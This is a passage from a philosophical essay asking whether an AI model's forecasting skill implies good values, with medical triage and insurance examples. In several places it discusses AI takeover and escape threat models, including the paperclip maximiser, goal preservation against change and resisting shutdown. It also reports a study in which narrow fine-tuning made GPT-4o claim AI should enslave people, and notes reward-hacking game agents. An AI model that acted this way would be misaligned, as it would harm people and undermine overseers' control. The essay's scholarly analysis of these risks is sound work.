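Hume's argument allows the forecast itself to be free of values. In a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the American philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot keep values out of their work. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, anyone would want to be much surer that a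 drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, where inductive risk is the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave everyone else to act on it. He thought this was the only sensible arrangement, because the same hypothesis can serve many purposes. The hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus doesn't determine how anyone will use the batch, so a scientist can't work out in advance how bad an error would be. On Jeffrey's view, a scientist on a triage line would report a probability of 12% and leave someone else to decide what to do.

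Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 12% accepts the hypothesis that it is 12%, and must have decided that the evidence for that was good enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a hypothesis about it. This seems right about a person's own state of mind, but it is less convincing about a model's output, because a hospital that shows nurses a figure of 12% has to accept that the model is calibrated for callers like theirs. Somebody decides how many local cases to check before switching the model on, and the harm a miscalibrated model could do is a reason to check more.

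Later philosophers examined the judgements made before anyone calculates a probability. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), discussed studies of rats that had consumed dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Triage data also contain borderline cases. A doctor reading an unclear scan has to record a clot or no clot, and a model that learns from thousands of these records will also learn how doctors tend to classify unclear scans.

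In 2012, Katie Steele made a related point about reporting. Scientific advisers often have to express their opinions using a coarse official scale, with terms such as "likely" and "very likely", and rounding up carries different risks from rounding down. A triage screen that shows green, amber and red instead of percentages has the same problem.

Values can also enter through an ordinary technical choice. Emergencies are rarer than non-emergencies, so developers sometimes make each emergency count for more during training. If they give emergencies a weight of w, a model trained in the usual way, by minimising a penalty called log loss, will tend to report

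q = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

where p is the true risk. With a weight of 10, a caller whose risk is 12% gets a score of about 58%. The developers may have chosen 10 because they think missed emergencies are ten times as bad, or simply because it made training work better. A nurse who reads the score as a probability and then applies her own 9% threshold will count the greater harm of a missed emergency twice, and will send in callers whose real risk is only about 1%.

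A defender of Jeffrey can reply that this error is correctable, since anyone who knows the weight can reverse the formula and recover the 12%. Borderline scans are harder to correct for, but developers could train one model on strict readings and another on generous ones, and report both results. Rudner's argument therefore shows that values usually influence a forecast and that a claim to have kept them all out deserves checking, but not that their influence must be large or hidden.

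### Who gains from a better forecast

The third argument grants that the forecast is perfect and free of values, and asks whom it helps. Part of the answer comes from a theorem that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Suppose someone has to choose an act a, and could first learn, for free, which of several pieces of evidence e is true. If she chooses without looking, the best she can expect is

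V(without) = the largest value, over all acts a, of Σ P(e) × EU(a given e)

If she looks first, she can choose a different act for each result:

V(with) = Σ P(e) × (the largest value, over all acts a, of EU(a given e))

The second figure is never smaller than the first, because whatever she learns, she can still do what she would have done anyway. The two are equal only if nothing she could learn would give her a better option.

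The theorem holds only if the evidence is free, she revises her probabilities correctly and acts on them, and looking at the evidence does not change how other people behave. The theorem concerns expected utility, so a true and relevant forecast can still lead to a worse outcome on a particular night. It also assumes expected utility theory. Lara Buchak has shown that an agent who gives bad outcomes more weight than that theory allows may sometimes have reason to refuse free evidence.

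The most important condition here is that EU in both formulas is the expected utility of the person choosing, judged by her own standards. Good's theorem therefore guarantees nothing about whether anyone else benefits.

Suppose an insurer has 100 members, each of whom pays 10 a year. Twenty of them will fall ill and cost 40 each. Without a forecast, the insurer can't tell who they are, but it covers everyone because the average member pays 10 and costs 8. It collects 1,000, pays out 800 and nets 200. With a perfect forecast, it drops the 20 who will fall ill, collects 800 from the rest, pays out nothing and nets 800.

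The insurer gains even from a mediocre forecast. It loses money on any member whose risk of illness is above 25%, since 25% of 40 is 10. Suppose a model flags 20 members, 10 of whom will fall ill. The insurer drops all 20 because their average risk is 50%, and keeps the other 80 because theirs is 12.5%.

| Forecast | Insurer nets | Ill members without cover | Their total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 |
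| Mediocre | 400 | 10 | 300 |
| Perfect | 800 | 20 | 600 |

Each ill member who loses cover saves a premium of 10 but must pay 40 for treatment, and so is 30 worse off. With a perfect forecast, the insurer's gain of 600 equals the ill members' total loss. The forecast didn't create wealth or prevent illness. If some of the 20 ill members can't afford treatment and get sicker, the overall outcome is worse than with no forecast.

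The model's ranking and calibration are both perfect. A public clinic could use the same list of 20 names to offer early treatment, and the people on it could then benefit from the model's accuracy. A law against dropping members because of predicted illness would also protect them, without changing the model's accuracy.

The perfect forecast can even hurt the insurer if the members see it too. The 80 who will stay healthy then have no reason to pay for insurance, which leaves the insurer with 20 people who each cost more than they pay. It therefore covers nobody and makes nothing, compared with the 200 it made when nobody had the forecast. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because here the forecast also changes how other people behave. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described in 1971 how information that arrives before people have insured themselves can destroy the insurance.

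This argument is a stronger objection than Hume's to trusting the better forecaster, because it describes a situation in which greater accuracy makes the people concerned worse off. But it depends on a conflict of interest between those people and whoever acts on the forecast. When a patient uses a forecast to choose her own treatment, the theorem's guarantee applies to her. A triage nurse who wants what is best for her callers is in nearly the same position, so better forecasts should help them. Whether a more accurate model benefits people therefore also depends on who will act on its forecasts and what they want.

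### Forecasting moral opinion

One response is to train the model on values as well. A model that can learn which callers have blood clots may also be able to learn what people think should happen to those callers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg similarly propose using AI to improve human moral judgements in bioethics. Sinnott-Armstrong later developed an approach with Jana Schaich Borg and Vincent Conitzer in their book *Moral AI*. According to Lindblom and Gustavsson's (2026) summary in *Computer programs for moral advice*, researchers would survey people's moral views, estimate how much weight people give to different considerations, correct the results for bias caused by ignorance, combine individual preferences into a group judgement, and build a model of the decision.

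Lindblom and Gustavsson, ethicists at Linköping University, find this approach highly plausible but think there are better ones. Their paper *Moral AI in Medical Decision Making* (2026) relies on three distinctions, which a kidney waiting list can illustrate.

They first distinguish preferences from reasons, and argue that a moral model should learn from reasons. Suppose most people surveyed would give a kidney to a 30-year-old before a 60-year-old. Some may think the younger patient will get more years out of it, while others may give the same answer because they think she deserves a turn at the years the older patient has already had. If the 30-year-old also has a disease that will kill her within two years, the first group's reason no longer applies and they may switch to the 60-year-old, but the second group's reason is, if anything, stronger. A model that has learned only the preference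 cannot distinguish the two groups.

A patient's reasons matter in individual treatment too. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* gives the example of a drug that may make the fingers or limbs swell, which a pianist will regard differently than a teacher or a professional runner would. If the pianist refuses the drug, her doctor needs to know why in order to guess what she would think of another one with different side effects.

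Patients may also want reasons for decisions that go against them. *Justifiability and AI* describes a patient called Tom who demands a justification after learning that an automated system has put him low in the queue for a kidney. Software can estimate afterwards which facts about Tom lowered his score, but the paper argues that this is the wrong sort of answer, because it gives no moral reason why people like him should wait longer.

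Lindblom and Gustavsson's second distinction is between ranking options and deliberating about them. Methods for eliciting preferences produce rankings or weights, and deliberation can change the ranking. *Limitations of Computational Morality* describes one well-known account of how this happens, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. People adjust their principles and their considered judgements about particular cases until the two fit, and they test the result against counterexamples. A transplant committee might begin with the principle that kidneys should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life, then notice that this puts people with certain disabilities near the bottom because they tend to die younger. If its members can't accept that, they will have to amend the principle, and the new principle may change their minds about other patients. The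 step in *Moral AI* that corrects for ignorance captures some of this, since people often change their views when they learn more. It is less clear that it captures what happens when people who already know all the facts find that two of their convictions conflict.

The third distinction, between prediction and judgement, matters most for claims about machine competence. A model trained on past committee decisions might put Tom fourteenth. This output is a forecast that a committee would put him fourteenth. To conclude that he ought to be fourteenth, someone must add the premise that the committee would be right, which is Hume's missing premise again. Lindblom and Gustavsson warn that people who confuse prediction with judgement will misinterpret the advice they get. The risk is realistic because people consult such a tool when they are unsure. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical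 Artificial Intelligence?* notes that an ethics committee may give the tool more authority than its own members because it represents so many earlier decisions, even though complex moral cases usually have no objectively correct answer.

Older systems trained on public opinion made obvious errors of judgement. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* reports that the ethics model Delphi rated torturing a cat in secret as cruel, but rated it "okay" if other people didn't see it. Delphi also rated genocide as acceptable if it created jobs. The paper treats these as faults in Delphi, and argues that learning from crowds could work better with suitable cases and a model that identified the morally relevant parts of a question. That seems fair, and current models handle such questions far better, but the improved model's output would still be a forecast of opinion.

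Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's stated aim also softens the criticism. A surgeon who has been awake for 20 hours might benefit from learning that she would normally have ranked two patients the other way round. She could then reconsider, and the judgement would still be hers. Lindblom and Gustavsson also leave open the possibility that machines will one day give moral advice, and they think that starting from reasons, deliberation and judgement would bring such advice closer.

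### More or less any goal

A system of that kind might recognise moral reasons as well as a thoughtful doctor does and still not act on them, just as the small models chose options they had judged wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* also allows for this possibility, although it argues that language models are closer to some aspects of moral competence than people generally believe.

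The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the most general form of this objection, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It is the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. The name compares intelligence and final goals to the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis does not limit its position on the other.

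Bostrom uses "intelligence" in a limited sense, to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which philosophers call instrumental rationality. The thesis is therefore directly relevant to forecasting models, since prediction is one of these skills. It is also easier to defend, because an agent with irrational preferences can still be intelligent in this sense. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom replies that even so, the man could be excellent at predicting and planning.

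Hume's theory of motivation also supports this view. He thought reason finds the means to people's ends, but only passions, such as desire or aversion, supply the ends. If he is right, a system's knowledge won't by itself give it a new goal, however much it learns. Bostrom welcomes this support but doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if some moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them, a highly intelligent agent might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

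Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs 20 years to check what its goal is will never get much done. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal isn't impossibly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

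Armstrong's main argument is that anyone who denies this must accept some extraordinarily strong claims. There would have to be some goal that no effective system could have. A rich society that badly wanted to build a system with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and a deep knowledge of AI. Neither training nor evolution could ever produce one. For most goals, Armstrong seems right about how strong these claims are. It would be strange if engineers could build a brilliant planner for hospitals but some law of nature stopped them from building one for an insurer that wanted to shed its sickest members.

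Some moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts, reject the thesis, as do some people with a more demanding idea of general intelligence. Those who accept it can easily read too much into it.

### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. People often mistake it for a claim about which combinations are likely, perhaps because "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated". They usually infer, mistakenly, that an intelligent machine will almost certainly have a bad goal because only a tiny fraction of the vast number of possible goals are good for people.

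That conclusion would follow if somebody picked the machine's goal at random. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but nearly all printed books contain sentences, because authors and publishers choose the strings. Armstrong similarly argues that a particular team will build each AI system, using particular methods, and will probably aim for a narrow range of goals. He adds that the team may fail to give the system the goal it intended, or may succeed and later realise that it wanted something else. How often that happens depends on engineering and on who is paying for the work, and the orthogonality thesis provides no estimate of it.

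Bostrom discusses likelihood elsewhere in the paper. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, like counting sand, than one with human-like values. That may be true of some designs, but it needs its own evidence. In a note, he also separates what is logically possible from how hard it would be in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal that respects people.

A hospital considering a model has good reason to check whether its goals are bad, because they could be, but that possibility doesn't show that the check would probably find something wrong.

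### No entailment, but perhaps a correlation

The other four arguments have the same limit. They show that good forecasting doesn't guarantee good values, but not that the two are unrelated. Forecasting skill could still be evidence of good values, just as a person's height helps predict their weight without determining it.

In a hypothetical market of 100 models, half forecast well. Forty of the good forecasters have appropriate priorities, as do 20 of the poor ones. Every argument above could hold in this market. No forecast implies an "ought", the insurer still profits by dropping its members, and ten models forecast well but have bad priorities. Yet a hospital that knew only how well each model forecasts would have good reason to trust the good forecasters more, since they are twice as likely to have appropriate priorities.

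A real correlation could arise in several ways. A developer with the money and care to build an accurate model may also take more care over what it does. A language model learns medicine from text that is full of people's opinions about how to treat patients. But an organisation in the insurer's position will pay for more accurate forecasts because it has a lot to gain from them, which could push the correlation the other way.

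The evidence from people is suggestive at best. Armstrong's list of famous scientists includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme in the Second World War. A hand-picked list can show that brilliance and cruelty sometimes go together, but not how often. Even a proper survey of scientists would not settle the matter for machines. Bostrom points out that human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds, and a link between intelligence and decency in people might depend on something that machines lack.

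Only observing actual models can settle how strong the correlation is. Even a strong correlation would be a poor substitute for examining a model's priorities directly. In the imaginary market, one in five skilled models would rank patients badly, and no one could identify those models from their forecasting records.

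## The view that high intelligence brings moral insight

Skill and good values might be more than correlated. Some philosophers argue that a mind able to understand everything else would also come to understand what matters, and would act on it. If they are right, a hospital has less reason to check the priorities of an extremely capable system, because whatever made it so capable would also have improved its priorities.

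The philosopher Leonard Dung rejects this view in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, but his plain-language summary of the paper includes an example that supports the view, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, while much of the German population did. Perhaps their intellect helped them to see what was wrong with Nazism. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts under a 1933 law, so they didn't need unusual insight to oppose the government.

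The philosophical arguments don't depend on such examples. Most of them concern a superintelligence, a system that is far better than people at virtually every kind of thinking.

### Reflecting on a goal

One route to this view starts from a common argument that AI could cause human extinction. AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. If the orthogonality thesis is also true, the AI might then pursue a goal that leaves no room for people. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that both premises are true, but that "intelligence" means something different in each:

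1. To escape human control, a system would need general intelligence like that of people, which includes stepping back from a task to consider the wider situation.
2. A mind that can do this can also reflect on its goals and revise them, sometimes on moral grounds, as people do.
3. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which finds good means to a goal it takes as given.
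4. So the two premises can't be combined to show that superintelligent AI threatens human extinction.

Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may realise that losing a battle will help to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, since it plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board.

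Müller and Cannon then imagine a far more powerful descendant of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who fear extinction suppose that it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning. Yet they apparently suppose that it could never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume that the program could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

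The same puzzle could arise in a hospital. Suppose a system has the goal of shortening waits in an emergency department, and works out that waits would fall if ambulances took patients to the next town. It would be odd if a system that could look so far beyond the department for a solution couldn't also consider why anyone wanted shorter waits.

Müller and Cannon claim only that one argument for extinction risk from AI fails. This does not show that a superintelligence would be good, and they accept that a system with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

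The mathematician Olle Häggström replies that the extinction argument requires only instrumental intelligence. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but argues that it would judge them by the goals it already has. Suppose an AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It still has the paperclip goal while it considers this, so it chooses whichever option would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep that goal. Dung makes the same point with football. If I want my team to win, I have a reason not to start wanting the other team to win, because I might then switch sides.

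The paperclip-making AI might still change its goal under pressure. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The weaker AI agrees because this leaves more paperclips than refusing would. It has gained a better goal without any moral insight, and a stronger AI with worse aims could have given it a worse goal in the same way.

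Häggström also addresses the thoughts that the Go-playing system never seems to have, by distinguishing the ability to consider a claim from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence would make it less likely to conclude that it is. Similarly, if "better" just means "wins more games of Go", keeping a promise is not better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. This answer assumes that there is no objective sense of "better" for the system to discover. Häggström admits that most of his reply would fail if there were one and knowing it compelled a system to act on it.

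People sometimes change what they ultimately want, which is a difficulty for Häggström. He suggests they do so because they don't clearly know what they want to begin with. Dung suggests comparing an AI's final goal with a basic drive, such as the need for oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. Both answers work best for an AI with a single, sharply defined goal.

### Working out what a goal means

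The philosopher Steve Petersen doubts that an AI could start with such a goal, unless the goal was very simple. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that even "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open. Do staples count? Do clips count if they are too small to hold any paper? An instruction to minimise harm to people who call a triage line leaves even more open, such as whether harm includes the fright of an ambulance arriving, or a risk that the caller has knowingly accepted. Developers can't answer every such question in advance, so the system would have to work out some of the answers itself. Petersen thinks that this would lead it towards ethics:

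1. An agent with a complex goal has to learn what that goal is.
2. It learns this by seeking coherence, which means making possible versions of the goal fit with each other and with what it knows about the world.
3. A coherent agent has to plan in a way that its future selves will go along with.
4. For software that can copy and alter itself, there is no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants, or between its past selves and the people who designed it. Nor is there a sharp line between its designers' goals and everyone else's.
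5. So it has to make everyone's goals fit together, and doing that is more or less what ethical reasoning is.

The second step is Petersen's answer to an old puzzle. If an agent judges its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal. If it has no further standard, any change to its goal is arbitrary and it hasn't learned anything. Yet people do seem to learn what is worth wanting. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, most readers think he has changed what he fundamentally values and is better for it. Petersen suggests that coherence can guide such changes without being another goal. In *Machines learning values*, Petersen (2020) lists the puzzle among three philosophical problems for designing systems that learn human values.

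To support the third step, Petersen disputes Bostrom's claim that Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, could still plan well. He uses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a character called Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to carry her to the hospital. Hortense is planning badly, even by her own standards, if she has to plot against herself every week.

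But a coherent agent can still be monstrous. Petersen discusses an objection by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who argued that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. Petersen relies on the fourth step to rule out such an agent, and that step seems the weakest. A system can learn what its designers wanted without coming to want it too. Many people understand that evolution favoured traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, yet decide not to have children. There are also many coherent ways to reconcile conflicting goals. A triage policy that treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as a needless referral can be as coherent as one that treats it as ten times as bad.

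Petersen acknowledges that his argument wouldn't apply if a system had nothing to learn about its goal, which might happen if someone specified a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and dimensions. He gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, partly because that conclusion depends on many claims all being true. Five independent claims that are each 80% likely, for example, have only about a 33% chance of all being true.

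Even so, Petersen's argument weakens Häggström's reply. The paperclip-making AI kept its goal because it could judge each option by how many paperclips would result. A system that is still working out its goal has no such fixed standard, so its values might change for better or worse.

### Learning about people

For the American philosopher Peter Railton, the link between intelligence and ethics comes from the way minds learn. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that there may be a "root connection" between responding well to evidence and responding well to what matters morally. His reasoning can be set out like this:

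1. To predict the world well, a learner has to model other people's goals, beliefs and feelings, and has to do so from viewpoints other than its own.
2. To learn from other people, it has to trust and cooperate with them by default, and become more selective with experience.
3. Responding well to moral features of a situation draws on the same models and the same dispositions.
4. So general intelligence and moral sensitivity tend to develop together, and it would be hard to remove the second without damaging the first.

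Much of Railton's evidence comes from young children. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their actions. In their second year, they try to help a stranger who is failing at a task, without encouragement or reward. Three- and four-year-olds in several cultures will resist a rule from an adult in authority if they think it unfair or too harmful. Most of this doesn't have to be explicitly taught. Railton also notes that a two-year-old is said to be about as good at solving problems alone as a chimpanzee of the same age, but that children can cooperate on shared tasks in ways that even adult chimpanzees can't. He thinks this cooperation is a large part of why people go on to learn so much more than chimpanzees.

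Railton finds signs of the same abilities in adults' moral judgements. For years he has asked his students about imaginary runaway trolleys. In one case, five workers will die unless you beckon to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and stop it with his body. Between 60% and 70% of students say that you shouldn't beckon. In another, you can wave the five workers off the track, but a bystander will see you, step the same way and be killed. Between 70% and 90% say that you should wave. Both gestures save five people and lead one to his death. Railton also asks the students how much they would trust a roommate who had done each. Most would trust the roommate less for beckoning, but the usual answer about waving is that it would make no difference. He suggests that when people judge an act, they imagine what sort of person would do it, which takes the same understanding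 of people that they use to predict behaviour. He describes these classroom polls as only suggestive.

Psychopathy seems to fit Railton's account too. He cites research finding that psychopaths have serious difficulty paying attention, controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and successful, but answers that exploiting a community of people who share knowledge is different from building one. Self-driving cars that pooled their data would learn to drive safely faster than cars that each kept their data for strategic advantage.

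That answer applies less well to a machine that doesn't need to build such a community. A language model can learn from the vast amount of text that cooperative people have already written. It could benefit from their honesty without being honest itself, as a successful fraudster does.

Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is not about moral understanding. The thesis allows that a superintelligence might be the best moral philosopher in the world, as long as it might also not care about acting morally. A con artist and a good nurse both need to know what frightens an elderly person, but they use that knowledge differently. On Railton's account, a machine might show something like empathy by modelling what other people want and giving what they want some weight for its own sake. Modelling what people want clearly helps with prediction, but it is much less clear that giving it weight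 does.

Dung then says that an argument against the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. He thinks none of the arguments he discusses attempts this. That seems slightly unfair to Railton, whose second premise is about dispositions as well as understanding. If a learner had to be cooperative to become highly intelligent, that would come close to meeting Dung's condition. But a disposition to cooperate while learning isn't yet a final goal, and an agent could cooperate for purely selfish reasons.

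Current training methods give some support to Dung's view. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify, and it can become very good at this even when the reward makes little sense. Systems that play video games have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collected points. Dung leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce a superintelligence's wide range of abilities. He is also unsure how far the point extends to systems trained in other ways.

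Railton's claim describes a tendency, so a single brilliant and cruel machine wouldn't refute it. It also isn't limited to superintelligence. According to Kiener's summary, *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, Railton is mainly concerned with the partially intelligent systems that people already use.

### A narrow lesson that spread

An experiment shows that different parts of a language model's conduct can be closely connected. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, without any warning about the flaws.

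The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. In some answers, the model claimed that AI should enslave people, and in others it offered dangerous advice. The rate reached about 50% in the most affected model the researchers tested.

This partly supports Railton. Nobody had trained the model to be hostile to people, but a change in how it wrote code also changed how it answered questions on quite different subjects. Developers couldn't alter one part of its conduct separately from the rest. However, the experiment doesn't show that learning a skill improves a model's values, since the training made this model's conduct worse.

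A comparison in the same study suggests that the coding skill did not cause the hostility. The researchers trained another copy of the model on insecure code, but in these examples the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly hostile. Both copies had learned to write insecure code, but only the first had learned to give it to people who hadn't asked for it and didn't know it was insecure. The first copy seems to have generalised from the bad conduct in its examples, or perhaps from the kind of character that would behave that way.

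The result therefore suggests that some values are linked to others, with skill playing a smaller part. The same link might mean that training a model to be honest in one area makes it more honest in others, but the experiment on insecure code didn't test that. Even if such training worked, the improvement would come from the developers' choice of examples, and a developer with worse aims could choose worse ones. A hospital that retrains a model for a task as narrow as writing discharge letters would also be wise to check how it behaves on other tasks afterwards.

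### If there are moral facts

In a third argument, intelligence leads to good conduct by way of moral truth. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, discusses it as one of four challenges to a theory of AI goals that includes the orthogonality thesis. The argument has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
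2. People or machines can come to know these truths, and a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. This is a strong form of moral internalism.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

Häggström concluded that the four challenges were "far from conclusive". In 2021 he called the combination this argument needs the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but accepts that it could be true, and that the paperclip-making AI would then probably give up its goal. The tall order is stronger than the third premise above because it requires the AI to be compelled to act on the moral truth. A nurse can feel some motivation to send a caller to hospital without being compelled to do so, and may keep the caller at home because a manager wants fewer referrals.

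The popular case for this view compares morality with mathematics. A machine clever enough to take over the world would work out calculus even if nobody had programmed it in. If good reasoning can also reach moral truths, it would be strange for the machine to miss only those. People are a kind of precedent, because evolution favoured minds that helped them survive and reproduce. They have used those minds to reach conclusions that serve neither end, including that they should care about strangers and animals.

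The comparison with mathematics may fail. Mathematical mistakes tend to be noticeable because they lead to contradictions or to practical failures such as a collapsed bridge. The coherent Caligula's views contain no contradiction, and his plans may work. A contributor to the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Suicide chess has nearly the same rules as chess, but the aim is to lose. Someone could know everything about how the pieces move without knowing which game to play. A realist would answer that moral facts include facts about what is worth aiming at, so knowing everything would settle the matter. This answer is reasonable if realism is true, but the machine would still need a way to find those facts.

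Evolution may also be a poor precedent. Some philosophers argue that natural selection favoured moral beliefs that were useful, whether or not they were true, so people have little reason to trust their moral beliefs. These evolutionary debunking arguments threaten the second premise, because a machine that learned its ethics from people would inherit the same unreliable beliefs. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that such arguments raise problems even for saying what it would mean to give AI the right values.

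Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers on how many experts accept the premises. The survey reports these figures for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is and how anyone could know it.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Share of metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral facts? | Realism | 65.35% |
| | Anti-realism | 25.88% |
| Do moral judgements necessarily motivate? | Internalism | 41.18% |
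| | Externalism | 44.80% |

If 65% of metaethicists are realists and 41% are internalists, the share who are both could be anywhere from 6% to 41%. Multiplying the two figures gives about 27%, but this is correct only if realists are as likely as other metaethicists to be internalists. Dung thinks they are less likely. Someone who thinks that moral judgements describe objective facts can easily suppose that a person might know those facts and not care, as a person might know that smoking is harmful and not care.

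Even the exact number wouldn't give the probability that the argument is sound, because the share of philosophers who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is true. The survey had no question about the second premise, although Dung says that few philosophers today doubt that moral truths are knowable if they exist. Many of the 41% may accept only a form of internalism too weak to support the conclusion.

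### Knowing without caring

The standard objection to internalism is the amoralist. Suppose that Ruth, a professor of medical ethics, wrote her hospital's rules for allocating kidneys, and colleagues rightly trust her advice on hard cases. A rich patient offers her money to move him up the waiting list. She can explain exactly why accepting would be wrong and name the patient who will probably die as a result. She takes the money without hesitation or guilt. Ethics interests her as a subject, but she has never cared about doing what it requires. If she had felt torn, she would have been weak-willed rather than an amoralist.

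A strong internalist has to say that Ruth does not really judge it wrong to take the bribe. According to the philosopher R. M. Hare, someone like Ruth may be using "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly "what other people call wrong". Other internalists think that she lacks a full grasp of moral concepts. But few internalists deny that someone could write Ruth's books, give Ruth's advice and still take the bribe.

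Dung replies that strong internalism is a claim about when to call something a moral judgement, and doesn't predict that learning more will make an agent care. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, a strong internalist could say that it had never made a sincere moral judgement. Dung remarks that this "is not comforting." The same applies to the small models in Reblitz-Richardson's study, which called one option right and chose the other. An internalist might deny that the models had made any moral judgement, but their entries in the hospital's records would be the same.

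A defender of the third argument might say that a superintelligence must have real moral knowledge because, by definition, it exceeds people in every kind of thinking. On that definition, a system that could only talk about morality as Ruth does would not be a superintelligence. That may be a fair use of the word, but such a system could still be better than any person at medicine, persuasion and planning, and people would have just as much to fear from it.

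Many internalists hold a weaker view than the third premise. According to conditional internalism, a moral judgement motivates only people who meet a further condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Philosophers add such a condition to allow for cases like severe depression. A severely depressed doctor may sincerely judge that she ought to phone a patient about bad test results, yet feel no inclination to do it.

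No one knows whether a superintelligence would meet these conditions. There is little reason to expect it to be psychologically normal by human standards. Whether it would be practically rational depends on the definition. If practical rationality is only choosing good means to one's ends, the coherent Caligula has it and still isn't moved by what is right. If it also includes responding properly to moral reasons, then calling a superintelligence practically rational assumes the argument's conclusion.

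The truth may lie somewhere between the orthogonality thesis and the tall order. Häggström credits Armstrong with a way to picture the possibilities, which is to follow an AI's goals as it reflects on them until they stop changing. The goals could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis holds, but would always settle on what morality requires if the tall order holds. There could also be a limited number of places where they might settle, some good and some terrible, in which case developers would have to start the system close enough to a good one.

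Even a system that knew the moral truth and always acted on it might not do what people hope. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if only the total amount of pleasure mattered. A perfectly moral superintelligence would then have reason to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. A milder conflict could arise in any hospital with a limited budget, where a patient might want every treatment that could give her another month, but a system that impartially maximised wellbeing might spend the money on someone else.

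## The view that a patient's values can be predicted

A model could avoid imposing its own priorities on a patient by using hers. Some bioethicists think this is possible even when she can no longer state her priorities. They accept that a survival forecast doesn't settle which values should guide a decision, but they regard what a particular person wants as another fact a model could learn to predict.

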